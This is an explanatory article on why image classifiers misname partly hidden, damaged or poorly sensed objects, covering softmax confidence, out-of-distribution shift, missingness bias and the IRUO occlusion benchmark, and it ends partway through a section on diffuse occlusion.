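# How recognition systems fail when objects are partly hidden or damaged

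## When does a hidden or damaged object fall outside what a model has learned?

Object recognition is the task of naming what an image shows. Most computer systems that do this are classifiers, programs that choose one name for an image from a fixed list of categories, such as "car", "cyclist" and "dog". Engineers train a classifier with an algorithm that adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until it gives the right names to a large set of labelled example images. Factory inspection lines, medical imaging tools and driver-assistance systems use classifiers.

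Models recognize familiar objects less reliably when the objects are behind hedges, have pieces missing, or are seen through a dirty lens. Whether such an image falls outside what a model has learned depends on what the model has stored about its categories and how much information about the object the image still contains.

### From an image to a name

Most current classifiers are deep neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic steps arranged in layers. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, describe the chain as two parts. All the layers except the last turn the image into a feature vector *h*, a list of typically hundreds or thousands of numbers. The last layer scores each category *c* by multiplying *h* entry by entry with that category's list of weights *w_c*, summing the products and adding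 a constant *b_c*. The score is therefore *w_c · h + b_c*, and the network chooses the category with the highest score.

A function called softmax then converts the scores into shares of 1. It raises the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. If an image scores 4 for "cat", 2 for "dog" and 1 for "fox", the powers are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, and the shares are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The largest share, here 0.84, is the softmax confidence. The shares add up to 1 (apart from rounding) whatever the image shows.

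### What a network remembers about a category

A trained network keeps only its weights, not its training images, and it is not obvious that the weights amount to a memory of anything. The simplest memory of a category would be a prototype, which is a typical feature vector, often the average over the category's training examples. A system with one prototype per category could classify a new image by finding the nearest prototype.

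Nobody programs that rule into an ordinary deep network, but training pushes networks towards it. Papyan and colleagues trained networks of three standard designs on seven image collections, which ranged from handwritten digits to the large photograph collection ImageNet. They continued training long after the networks had all but stopped making mistakes on the training images. Four changes went together, and they named the process neural collapse:

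- The feature vectors of each category's training images gathered ever more tightly around the category average.
- The category averages moved until they were all equally far from the overall average, with equal angles between them.
- The last layer's weights for each category came to point in the same direction as that category's average.
- The network's choice came to coincide with choosing the nearest category average. On test images, which the networks had not trained on, the proportion of disagreements fell towards zero.

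The last change follows from the others with a little algebra. Let *u* be the image's feature vector and *v_c* the average of category *c*, both measured from the overall average. The squared distance between them is |*u*|² − 2*u·v_c* + |*v_c*|². The first term is the same for every category, and so is the last, because the category averages are equally far from the overall average. The nearest category average is therefore the one with the largest product *u·v_c*. Once the weights line up with the averages, the last layer ranks categories by this same product, so it picks the category with the nearest average. The weights then serve as stored prototypes, and in this sense a deep network has a category memory.

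Real networks only approximate this. Full collapse requires training long past zero training error, as *MahaVar* (2026), a paper on detecting unfamiliar inputs, notes, although the tendency appears earlier and across many designs. A more serious problem is that collapse occurs reliably on training images but not on test images, and more of it on the training set can accompany worse performance on the test set, as *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) reports. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) also cites earlier work in which uneven data caused the weights for rare categories to collapse together.

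These objections count heavily against neural collapse as an explanation of why networks succeed on new images. They weaken the narrower claim about memory less, because a new image can land far from its category's average and still be closer to that average than to any other category's.

Further support comes from networks trained without any clean images. In *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*, Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) took three collections of small greyscale images and replaced each training pixel with random noise at a set probability, keeping the labels correct. With 80% of the pixels replaced, small networks still classified roughly 70% or more of clean test images correctly. A mathematical analysis of very wide networks under very heavy noise explains why. To a first approximation, such a network learns the average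 clean image of each category and assigns a new image to the category whose average it most resembles. These are averages of pixels rather than of deep features, and the networks were simple, so the result shows that prototypes can arise from training but not how a large photograph classifier stores its categories.

The prototype picture can also describe the effect of degrading an image. In *Neural Collapse in Test-Time Adaptation*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2025) used photographs with artificial noise or snow at graded strengths and measured how far each feature vector lay from the weights of each category. The feature vectors of misnamed images lay far from the weights of the right category and much nearer to those of the wrong one. This is almost true by definition, because the model had chosen the wrong category. The informative result is that the gap between the two distances widened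 as the corruption grew stronger.

### Covered, damaged, or badly seen

Occlusion occurs when something between an object and the sensor (the occluder) hides part of the object, as when a hedge hides part of a parked car. The hidden part still exists, but the image shows the hedge in its place, so the network computes its feature vector from both the car and the leaves.

When a hammer loses its head, the object itself has changed, so a better viewpoint would not reveal the missing part. How much this damage affects recognition depends on which part is missing. *Object Recognition in Mental Representations*, an article on human mental imagery, predicts in a thought experiment that a bare wooden handle would bring "hammer" to mind much less readily than a head without a handle would.

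Mud on a reversing camera's lens is an example of sensor degradation. The signal is lost at or before the sensor, although the object is whole and nothing in the scene covers it. Fog, smoke, glare and electronic noise have a similar effect, and they often spoil much of the image rather than a single object.

In all these examples the correct label usually stays the same. The car behind the hedge is still a car. Researchers call data out-of-distribution (OOD) when it comes from a different distribution than the training data, and they distinguish two kinds of shift. In covariate shift, the inputs look different but their correct labels don't change. In semantic shift, the inputs belong to categories that were absent from training. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates semantic shift with a model that learned only cats and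 dogs and then receives a picture of an airplane, so none of the labels it can choose is correct. A model that has learned cars can still label the car behind the hedge correctly, so this is covariate shift, as are most cases of covering, damage and poor sensing.

*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) proposes that covariate shift and semantic shift are separate axes. Its example of covariate shift is driving at night, and its example of semantic shift is encountering a bicycle for the first time. An image can therefore show both shifts, as when an unfamiliar vehicle appears in fog.

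Whether a flaw counts as covariate shift or semantic shift depends on the categories the model has learned. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied ink marks in two settings. One model classified photographs of skin lesions as malignant or benign. Ink on the skin did not change whether a lesion was malignant, so it counted as covariate shift. Another model classified metal nuts as defect-free, bent, flipped or scratched. An ink mark was a new kind of defect outside these categories, so it counted as semantic shift. A bent nut was not a shift for that model, because "bent" was one of the categories it had learned.

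Whether a hidden or damaged object falls outside what a model has learned also depends on the training images. When Tahmassebpur and colleagues added noise to both training and test images, networks were most accurate at a given level of test noise if they had trained at about that level, rather than on clean images. A partly hidden object therefore falls outside what a model has learned if the training images contained little like it, not merely because part of it is hidden.

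### What even an ideal observer loses

If a model has trained on many partly covered objects and still does worse on them than on whole ones, the cause may be ambiguity in the images rather than a flaw in the model. Vision scientists compare real systems with an ideal observer, an imaginary decision-maker that knows how likely every image is under every category and makes the best possible use of that knowledge. *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science* (Yuille and Kersten, 2026) describes this observer as minimising the Bayes risk, which is the average penalty for its errors. If all errors are penalised equally, it picks the most likely category for each image. It can still be wrong, because some images fit more than one category.

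Suppose a shelf holds equal numbers of mugs and handleless cups that are identical except for the handle, which always points to the right. The ideal observer makes no errors when it can see the whole object. If a box hides the right side in 40% of the images, regardless of which type of object is there, those images look the same for both types. The observer has to guess and is wrong half the time, so it misclassifies 20% of all images. A classifier that scores 80% on this shelf is therefore doing as well as possible, while one that scores 65% loses 15 points through its own shortcomings. If the box hides the left side instead, the ideal observer still makes no errors, because it can see whether there is a handle.

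Liu, Zhang and Xiong (2019), in *On The Classification-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff*, proved the general version for two categories. They showed that degrading the images can never reduce the lowest error rate that any classifier can reach. The ideal observer achieves this rate, which is a sum over all possible images. Each image contributes either the probability that it occurs with the first category or the probability that it occurs with the second, whichever is smaller. The rate stays the same only if no degraded image could have come both from an original that favours one category and from an original that favours the other. This condition holds when the left side of the cups is hidden, but not when the right side is.

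Nobody knows the probabilities for real photographs, so nobody can calculate the best possible accuracy exactly. Yuille and Kersten suggest treating well-trained deep networks as approximate ideal observers, but there is no guarantee that these networks reach the best possible accuracy, and people outperform them on many tasks. The accuracy of the best available network is therefore only a lower bound on what is possible. Human scores are another reference point, which is one reason some benchmarks, including the one in *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion* (2024), also test people on covered objects. Taken alone, a drop in accuracy between whole and covered objects doesn't separate the effect of the information lost to the covering from the model's failure to use what remained.

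### When no label is left

When enough of an object is hidden or missing, what remains may fit many categories about equally well. Experiments show that human recognition can fail abruptly. In *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*, Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016) searched for the smallest pieces of photographs that people could still name. The experimenters kept cropping an image or lowering its resolution until more than half of the participants failed to identify the object (Funke and colleagues, 2021, *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*). More than 15,000 people took part. Near the limit of recognition, one more small reduction was often enough to make people fail. Ullman's slides, *Atoms of Recognition in Human and Computer Vision*, show one pair of images in which the share of people who named the object fell from 0.93 to 0.03,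 and another in which it fell from 0.88 to 0.14. The average drop was 0.71.

Cropping or blurring an image differs from covering an object, and people don't always use all the available evidence. On the same crops, the average drop for machine vision algorithms was only 0.14, so people may fail before the evidence runs out. Still, the experiments make it doubtful that any fixed percentage of covering could mark the boundary. Losing even a small part can prevent recognition if that part distinguishes one category from another, as the handle did for the cups on the shelf.

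Covariate shift thus covers a wide range of corruptions. Anthony and colleagues describe a continuum from harmless ones to ones that invalidate the task, with no agreed line between them. In the most severe cases, the categories are unchanged, but the cues needed to tell them apart are hidden, distorted or gone, so a system can be right only by chance. Researchers disagree about which corrupted images a system should try to recognise and which it should flag as unreadable.

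Flagging requires a detector, a rule that scores how suspect each input is. The usual measure of a detector is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen bad input scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. Suppose three covered objects score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three clear ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Of the nine possible pairs of one covered and one clear object, the covered object scores higher in all but one (0.4 against 0.5), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A perfect detector reaches 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. Some papers report the AUROC as a percentage.

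Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then used distances between feature vectors to detect pictures of dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, close to the 0.5 expected from chance. Training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, and its feature vectors for the two overlapped heavily. AUROC measures only how well a detector ranks inputs. Whoever deploys the detector still has to choose the score at which it raises an alarm, and a high AUROC doesn't determine how many false alarms that threshold will produce.

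## Why do models name the wrong object instead of none?

A classifier with a fixed list of categories answers every image with a name from that list, even when the image shows almost nothing. It can also give a wrong name high softmax confidence. A made-up example with three categories reproduces the main failures of much larger systems and is small enough to work through by hand.

### A jug, a mug and a bowl

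Suppose a system describes objects by four parts: handle, rim, spout and base. It records 1 for each part it detects and 0 for each part it doesn't. Its prototypes are jug (1, 1, 1, 1), mug (1, 1, 0, 1) and bowl (0, 1, 0, 1). A category's score is minus the squared distance between the image's description and the category's prototype. Because every value is 0 or 1, the squared distance is the number of parts on which the two differ. Softmax then turns the scores into shares.

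An intact jug matches the jug prototype on every part, differs from the mug prototype on one part and differs from the bowl prototype on two. The scores are 0, −1 and −2, and *e* raised to those powers gives 1, 0.368 and 0.135. Dividing the jug's value of 1 by the total, 1.503, gives jug a share of 0.665.

If a box hides the jug's spout, the system detects no spout and records a 0 for it. The description becomes (1, 1, 0, 1), which matches the mug prototype exactly, and mug scores 0.576. If someone leaves the lens cap on, the system detects no parts at all. The nearest prototype to (0, 0, 0, 0) is the bowl, because it has the fewest parts, and bowl scores 0.665.

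| Input | Description | Squared distance to jug, mug, bowl | Share for jug, mug, bowl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact jug | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0, 1, 2 | **0.665**, 0.245, 0.090 |
| Jug with covered spout | (1, 1, 0, 1) | 1, 0, 1 | 0.212, **0.576**, 0.212 |
| Blank image | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 4, 3, 2 | 0.090, 0.245, **0.665** |
| Jug with covered spout, spout skipped | (1, 1, –, 1) | 0, 0, 1 | **0.422**, **0.422**, 0.155 |

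The blank image gets the same confidence as the intact jug because softmax depends only on the differences between distances. The intact jug lies at distances 0, 1 and 2 from jug, mug and bowl, and the blank image lies at 2, 3 and 4 from bowl, mug and jug. The extra 2 in each distance multiplies every softmax term by the same factor, which cancels when softmax divides by the total. Softmax confidence therefore measures how much closer the nearest prototype is than the others, however far away it is.

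The system labels the blank image "bowl" because that is the nearest prototype, even though the image is unlike everything the system has learned. A system that also checked the distance to the nearest prototype could detect this, because the distance is 2 and a good match would give 0. The jug with the covered spout is a harder problem. Its distance from the mug prototype is 0, so no rule that uses only the four-part description can distinguish it from a real mug. Damage can have the same effect, since a mug that has lost its handle becomes (0, 1, 0, 1), which matches the bowl prototype exactly.

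If the system knows that a box hides the spout, it can leave the spout out of the comparison, and jug and mug then tie at 0.422 (last row of the table). This result is sensible because the handle counts against a bowl and nothing visible separates a jug from a mug. The original system went wrong because it used 0 for both "there is no spout" and "the spout is not visible".

### Lost evidence

Although deep networks don't work with named parts, the example scores categories in the same way as a deep network's last layer. The algebra used for neural collapse shows that, apart from a term shared by all categories, the scores match those of a last layer with weights 2*v_c* and constants −|*v_c*|², where *v_c* is the prototype of category *c*. The constants are −4 for jug, −3 for mug and −2 for bowl. For a blank image, the products of the weights and inputs are all zero, so the constants alone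 determine the name.

Something similar happens in trained networks. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as inputs became less like the training data, the outputs often drifted towards one fixed answer. This was close to the "optimal constant solution", the single output that would give the lowest average training error if the network had to ignore its input. For an ordinary classifier, that output is the proportion of each category in the training data, so ten equally common categories would each get 0.1.

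Kang and colleagues tested the networks on eight datasets, most of them photographs and one a set of product reviews. The test data included corrupted images, sketches, clip art, unfamiliar subtypes of known categories and patients from other countries. To measure how unusual each test set was, they trained a separate small model to distinguish it from the training data. It scored 0.5 if it could not tell the two apart and 1 if it always could. They also measured how far the main network's outputs were from the optimal constant solution. This distance tended to be smaller for more unusual test sets, fairly consistently across three training objectives.

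In Kang and colleagues' explanation, a network's weights respond strongly only to a limited range of patterns, mostly those that occurred in training. The features of an unusual image lie partly outside that range, so multiplying them by the weights gives smaller numbers. The signal shrinks further at each layer until the network's built-in constants dominate the output. To see what those constants produce, they calculated what a network would output if a late layer received no signal, and the result was close to the optimal constant solution. They observed the same shrinking signal in a network trained on ImageNet and proved a version of the result for simplified networks.

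When the training categories are equally common, this drift is useful because the shares move towards a tie and confidence falls. But if one category is much more common, confidence can stay high. Suppose 95% of the parts in a factory's training images were sound. The optimal constant solution is then 0.95 for "sound", so if the camera failed, a network that reverted to it completely would pass every part with 0.95 confidence, and an operator would see nothing odd in the output.

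Reversion also has exceptions, some of which matter for dirty or noisy sensors. Kang and colleagues trained one network to estimate age from photographs of faces. Blurring the photographs made its outputs revert, but impulse noise, which scatters extreme pixel values over the image, pushed them away from the constant and towards higher ages. The researchers suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. The signal inside the network grew under this noise instead of shrinking. The same happened with images the team had deliberately altered to fool a network.

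Later measurements conflict on whether feature vectors shrink for unfamiliar inputs. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) reports shrinkage in a network trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles. The network's feature vectors had only two numbers, and those for images of house numbers were close to zero. But *Mahalanobis++* (2025) reports that natural photographs from outside ImageNet's categories tend to have even larger feature vectors than ImageNet's own images. A likely reason is that such photographs are sharp and full of textures and shapes that the network responds to. It is therefore safer to expect shrinkage for a fading or blurred image than for a clear image of something unexpected.

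Moving away from the training data can raise or lower a model's confidence, depending on whether the move strengthens or weakens the signal. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018), an older paper, seems to contradict reversion. It showed that ReLU networks, a common type whose units pass positive numbers on and replace negative ones with zero, almost always give high-confidence answers far from their training data. The jug example shows both effects. Tripling every number in the intact jug's description gives (3, 3, 3, 3), whose squared distances to jug, mug and bowl are 16, 21 and 26. The input is now far from all three prototypes, yet jug's share rises to 0.993 because the gaps between the distances have grown. Halving the numbers instead puts the input at distance 1 from all three, so each gets a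 share of 0.333.

Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, help to reconcile the two findings. They proved that the outputs of very wide networks can grow without limit far from some training sets. A single layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers in a layer to a standard size, limits this growth. They also suggest why Kang and colleagues saw reversion even without that step. When inputs consist of very many numbers, as images do, the conditions for such growth rarely arise, and the network's response is roughly constant at moderate distances. Pixels also have a maximum brightness, so no camera can produce an image arbitrarily far from the training data. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, measured the same kind of growth on both sides of the training range in a network that used GELU, a smoother unit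 than ReLU. Ziomek and colleagues acknowledge that limiting the outputs doesn't make them correct.

### Misleading evidence

Covering an object also puts something else into the image. If a loop of cable lies beside the bowl, the system in the example may mistake it for a handle. The description then becomes (1, 1, 0, 1) and mug gets 0.576, even though the whole bowl is visible.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured this effect in networks trained on ImageNet. They were studying tools that explain a classifier's answer by blanking out parts of the image and recording how the answer changes. This method relies on blank patches being neutral.

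They compared two networks of similar size. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image and so needs a value for every pixel. ViT-S is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into square patches, turns each into a list of numbers called a token, and can run with some tokens missing. The team removed patches of 16 by 16 pixels, one after another, from 10,000 test images. They painted the patches black for ResNet-50 and left out the tokens for ViT-S. Leaving out tokens resembles skipping the spout in the last row of the table.

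When Jain and colleagues blacked out random patches covering half of each image, ResNet-50's answers were concentrated in a few categories unrelated to the pictures, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. It labeled one flatworm a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were black. Scattered black squares look somewhat like a crossword, so the network was apparently using the patches as evidence. The researchers call this distortion missingness bias.

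Lost information can't fully explain these errors. ResNet-50 changed its answers quickly even when researchers removed the least relevant patches first. By the time a quarter of the image was black, its new answers were largely unrelated to the old ones, as measured with a database that groups words by meaning. With the same patches removed, ViT-S usually kept its answer or switched to a related category.

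This comparison changes both the type of network and the way of removing patches, so the team also tested ViT-S with patches painted black. ViT-S then showed much less bias than ResNet-50, but more than when the team left the tokens out, so both differences seem to matter. ResNet-50 behaved much the same when the team filled the patches with the dataset's average colour or with random colours instead of black. Blurring the patches reduced the bias, though blurred patches keep some of the original image. Very large patches also produced less bias than small ones.

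The black squares misled ResNet-50 because they were unfamiliar, and retraining gives the clearest sign of this. When Jain and colleagues trained the network on images with half of the patches blacked out at random, it kept its original answers on blacked-out images far more often. This fits the earlier point that an obstruction is a problem mainly when the training images contained little like it.

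Black squares on a grid don't look much like the things that usually hide objects, and another of the team's tests came closer to ordinary occlusion. They took 21,634 photographs containing people, removed the people, and checked whether the networks still listed the same other objects. ResNet-50's list was more likely to change when a person was blacked out than ViT-S's list was when the person's tokens were dropped. *Combining Compositional Models and Deep Networks For Robust Object Classification under Occlusion* (2019) found that real occluders can do more harm than plain masks at lower levels of occlusion, and *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition* reports that fences and leaves are especially harmful.

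Later work has confirmed missingness bias and found it in more kinds of model. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows more masked images that ResNet-50 misidentifies but vision transformers identify correctly after dropping the masked tokens. But Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, found the bias in a vision transformer too. Their network correctly classified a brain scan as showing a tumour, but classified it as "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant regions and left the tumour visible. They also found the bias in a language model when they replaced words with a placeholder, and in models that classify rows of medical measurements.

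Sridhar and colleagues measured the bias by comparing how often a model chose each category on masked and clean inputs, with a score of 0 meaning that the frequencies matched. On one collection of medical images, the unmodified transformer scored 0.170. A transformer modified to ignore the missing patches, using Jain and colleagues' approach, scored only slightly better, at 0.150. Ignoring missing patches therefore does not reliably remove the bias, even if it worked well on ImageNet.

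A simple correction of the category scores did work. Sridhar and colleagues left the network unchanged and trained a small add-on that multiplies the network's scores by one set of numbers and adds another. On the same collection, this reduced the measure to 0.0088. They conclude that missingness bias is often "superficial", a distortion of the outputs rather than a deep fault in what the network has learned.

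A small correction can be enough in the jug example because writing 0 for a covered spout adds 1 to the jug's distance and nothing to the mug's or the bowl's, whatever the object is. Adding 1 to the jug's score undoes the error exactly and restores the tie at 0.422. But this requires information about whether the spout is covered. If the system makes the same correction for every image, each real mug also ties with the jug. Sridhar and colleagues likewise got better results from a set of corrections, each fitted to a particular amount of masking. Their measure would not detect the errors of a model that chose every category at the right frequency but gave the names to the wrong images.

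Several teams have looked for a neutral way to cover part of an image, with partial success. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026), a study of chest X-rays, a vision transformer gave too much weight to an annotation in the corner of the image. Replacing the annotation with a uniform grey patch increased the weight on the lungs nearly eightfold, but it also increased the weight on the corner, because the patch stood out. Filling the area with realistic tissue texture worked better, reducing the weight on the corner in 158 of 200 images. In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) greatly reduce the bias from masking by applying the mask at each layer of a convolutional network, so that the network processes only the uncovered pixels. They warn, however, that the shape of a mask can reveal the category, for example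 when it exactly matches the outline of a bird.

Jain and colleagues saw answers cluster in unrelated categories, whereas Kang and colleagues saw outputs drift towards the average of the training labels. The difference probably depends on what replaces the lost evidence. Blur leaves little for a network to respond to, while hard-edged squares or leaves may resemble something it has learned. Noise can have either effect, as the ageing faces show. Neither team made both measurements on the same covered objects, so this explanation is still a conjecture.

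### Forced choice

Lost or misleading evidence would do less harm if ordinary classifiers could decline to answer, but they are designed around what *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) calls the closed set assumption, that no categories exist beyond those in the training data. A network trained only on cats and dogs therefore labels every image as one or the other. A hidden object usually does belong to one of the known categories, but the network has no option to answer "cannot tell".

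*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) reported that rejecting answers with low softmax confidence helps somewhat but leaves deep networks vulnerable to images made to fool them. This method fails in the jug example because the blank image has the same confidence as an intact jug, and the jug with the covered spout has the same confidence as an intact mug. Any threshold that rejects the blank image or the covered jug therefore also rejects an intact object.

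The training objective gives networks no option to decline to answer. Every training image has a correct name, so declining is never right, and a network that reverts to the average of its training labels still picks a name. To see whether a different objective would change this behaviour, Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict the reward for each possible action, which was +1 for the right name, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining. With ten equally common categories, always giving the same name earns +1 a tenth of the time and −4 otherwise, an average of −3.5. Declining earns 0, so the constant prediction that such a network reverts to favours declining.

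On four image datasets, the reward-trained networks declined to answer more often as the images became more unusual, while ordinary classifiers almost never declined. The two earned similar rewards on familiar images, but the reward-trained networks earned higher rewards as the images became less familiar. The method depends on reversion, so it does not help when an occluder makes one object look like a good example of another.

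Adding a category for "none of these" has a similar limit. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that a suitably designed extra category prevents arbitrarily high confidence far from the training data, and that in ReLU networks it eventually outweighs all the original categories. In the jug example, giving "none" a fixed score of −1.5 means the blank image is classified as "none", with 0.523 against 0.317 for bowl. But the jug with the covered spout is still classified as a mug, with 0.510 against 0.114 for "none".

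People can't reliably judge by eye which images a network will treat as unlike anything it has learned. Li and colleagues point out that a cat-dog classifier may confidently label an airplane as one of the two, despite the lack of resemblance, if the image contains the features that separate cats from dogs. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reason why networks miss such mismatches. Existing detectors look for the absence of familiar features. During training, however, a network also learns small weights that suppress features of little use for separating its own categories, and some of those features could have shown that an input was unfamiliar. For example, a network trained only on jugs, mugs and bowls may suppress the features of a cardboard box. When Rabinowitz and colleagues used features from both before and after this suppression, they detected unknown categories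 better than earlier methods did.

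## How much accuracy does covering an object cost?

On sharp, well-sized pictures in one large benchmark, the best model was about 17 percentage points less accurate on objects more than half hidden than on whole ones, and people were about 15 points less accurate. On the benchmark's full set of video frames, the model's accuracy fell by about 30 points. Losses are far larger in other tests, and in some of them models do better than people. Much of the variation between tests comes from what the researchers used to hide the objects and how long people had to look.

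### The IRUO benchmark

Many earlier tests pasted artificial patches over photographs, sometimes of only a few types of vehicle. *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion* (Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues, March 2026) describes the Image Recognition Under Occlusion (IRUO) benchmark, which is built from video in which real things get in front of animals, people and other objects. It contains about 88,000 images of single objects cropped from the frames, in 23 categories, some as similar as bird, parrot and poultry. Each object is labelled as not hidden, up to half hidden, or more than half hidden.

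The team tested 14 configurations, each a network design with or without an extra training method. All the networks had already learned ImageNet's categories, and the team then trained them only on IRUO's images of whole objects. None of the objects in the test images had appeared in training.

For the comparison with people, the team picked 552 test images, eight for each category at each level, leaving out small and blurry ones. Twenty people each named 200 of these images by answering increasingly specific questions, taking about 18 seconds per image. The researchers then excluded the two people who did worst compared with others on the same images.

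| Accuracy on the human test images (%) | Whole | Up to half hidden | More than half hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.7 | 86.2 | 80.0 |
| Swin with Mixup | 94.0 | 83.7 | 77.2 |
| DeiT with CutMix | 88.6 | 83.2 | 73.4 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 79.9 | 69.0 | 62.0 |
| VGG-16 | 75.5 | 67.4 | 55.4 |
| CompositionalNet | 67.9 | 54.3 | 44.0 |

Swin and DeiT are vision transformers, and ResNeXt-50 and VGG-16 are convolutional networks. Mixup blends pairs of training images, and CutMix pastes part of one image into another. The best configuration, Swin with Mixup, scored 0.7 percentage points below people on whole objects, 2.5 points below when up to half of the object was hidden, and 2.8 points below when more than half was hidden. Each level has 184 images, so 2.8 points is about five images, and chance could account for the gap. Kassaw and colleagues conclude that better methods could still improve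 on Swin, but only modestly. Their conclusion depends on people being close to the best possible accuracy, and other tests give reason to doubt that they are.

On the full test set of about 26,000 images, which includes small and blurry ones, Swin with Mixup scored 89.4% on whole objects, 76.0% at the middle level and 59.7% on mostly hidden objects. That is a drop of 29.7 points from whole to mostly hidden, compared with 16.8 on the human test images. Covering an object seems to reduce accuracy more when the picture is already poor, although the mix of categories may also contribute to the larger drop. Neither figure isolates the effect of covering, because the levels contain different pictures rather than the same pictures with and without an obstruction.

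On the full test set, the 14 configurations ranked almost the same on covered objects as on whole ones. Their accuracy on whole objects ranged from 66.7% to 89.4%, and they all lost between 29 and 35 points when more than half of the object was hidden. CompositionalNet, which was designed specifically for covered objects, came last at every level of real covering. Kassaw and colleagues infer that improving recognition of whole objects is one way to improve recognition of covered ones. Although the losses in points were similar, Swin with Mixup kept 67% of its original accuracy and CompositionalNet only 48%, so by that measure the more accurate model was also more robust.

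Three broad levels can't show where accuracy starts to fall. *Emergence of a Shared Canonical Object Frame from In-the-Wild Videos* (2026) reports finer measurements, though for a model that estimates which way an object faces rather than what it is. The researchers put a single black rectangle over each object and enlarged it in steps. Accuracy fell only 5 points, from 79.8% with no rectangle to 74.8% when it covered 40% of the box around the object. Between 50% and 80% coverage, accuracy fell about 50 points, from 70.8% to 20.4%, passing through 44.0% at 70% coverage. If naming objects follows a similar curve, an average over everything "more than half hidden" depends heavily on how many of the images are near the top of that range.

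### Real and pasted obstructions

Pictures of real obstructions take effort to collect and label, so most researchers paste something over the object instead. To check whether this is a fair substitute, Kassaw and colleagues added five kinds of artificial occluder to the unobstructed objects in IRUO: white boxes, black boxes, boxes of random noise, zebra-striped boxes, and objects cut out of other photographs.

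All of these ranked the 14 configurations much as real obstructions did. The team used a statistical test that asks how often unrelated rankings would agree this well by accident, and the answer was less than once in 100 million. This rules out unrelated rankings, but it doesn't make the occluders interchangeable. The scores themselves differed a great deal:

| Accuracy with more than half hidden (%) | Real | Black boxes | Zebra stripes | Pasted objects |
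|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin with Mixup | 59.7 | 78.9 | 75.4 | 73.1 |
| DeiT | 57.4 | 74.8 | 35.9 | 73.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 46.8 | 54.0 | 40.5 | 41.3 |
| Plain vision transformer | 47.7 | 25.8 | 15.6 | 35.4 |

Testing Swin only with pasted occluders would overestimate its accuracy on objects behind real ones by 13 to 20 points. One likely reason is that the occluders were pasted onto otherwise clear pictures, while real obstructions tend to occur in crowded scenes. The object in front may even belong to another of the 23 categories, as when a dog stands in front of a cat, and the model then has to determine which animal to name. For ResNet-50, however, pasted objects and stripes reduced accuracy more than real obstructions did.

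The plain vision transformer behaved differently from the other models. It scored 80.0% on whole objects and 65.9% when real things hid up to half of each object, but only 41.1% with white boxes of similar extent and 36.7% with black ones. It fell from the middle of the ranking to last place. This is hard to reconcile with the common claim that transformers are robust to masking, and with Jain and colleagues' results for a small vision transformer.

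The transformer design is probably not to blame, because DeiT has nearly the same design and black boxes of that size did not lower its accuracy (86.2% with and without them). The two models differ mainly in how they were trained. The network that did lose accuracy may also have had a problem of its own. It scored only 67.4% on whole objects in the human test images, although other models did about as well or better on those images than on the full set. The safest conclusion is that being a transformer is a poor predictor of how a model will handle a box.

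Researchers who study human vision are less willing to accept artificial occluders. *Exposure to naturalistic occlusion promotes generalized, human-like robustness in deep neural networks*, a 2026 preprint, compared convolutional networks and transformers with 30 people and concluded that common artificial occluders are unsuitable for testing robustness to real ones. Networks trained with geometric shapes over the objects remained vulnerable to natural obstructions.

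This contradicts IRUO's result less than it seems to, because most of IRUO's networks had never trained on the test's artificial occluders, so those occluders gave few of them an advantage. Once a network has trained on such shapes, a test with similar shapes partly measures familiarity. In *Naturalistic dataset augmentations lead to more human-like recognition of occluded objects*, Coggan and Tong (2024) trained copies of one network with different occluders and found that accuracy depended strongly on how closely the training occluders resembled those in the test. Tests with pasted occluders are therefore reasonable for ranking models that have not trained on such occluders, but they are a poor way to predict how often a model will be right on the road or in a factory.

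### Fences, leaves and snow

A fence and a wall can hide the same share of a car, but the car shows through many small gaps in the fence. Kassaw and colleagues call this kind of covering diffuse occlusion. They measure diffuseness as the average share of an occluding pixel's neighbours that are not part of the occluder. This share is low for a solid block, where only edge pixels have uncovered neighbours, and high for a fine mesh.

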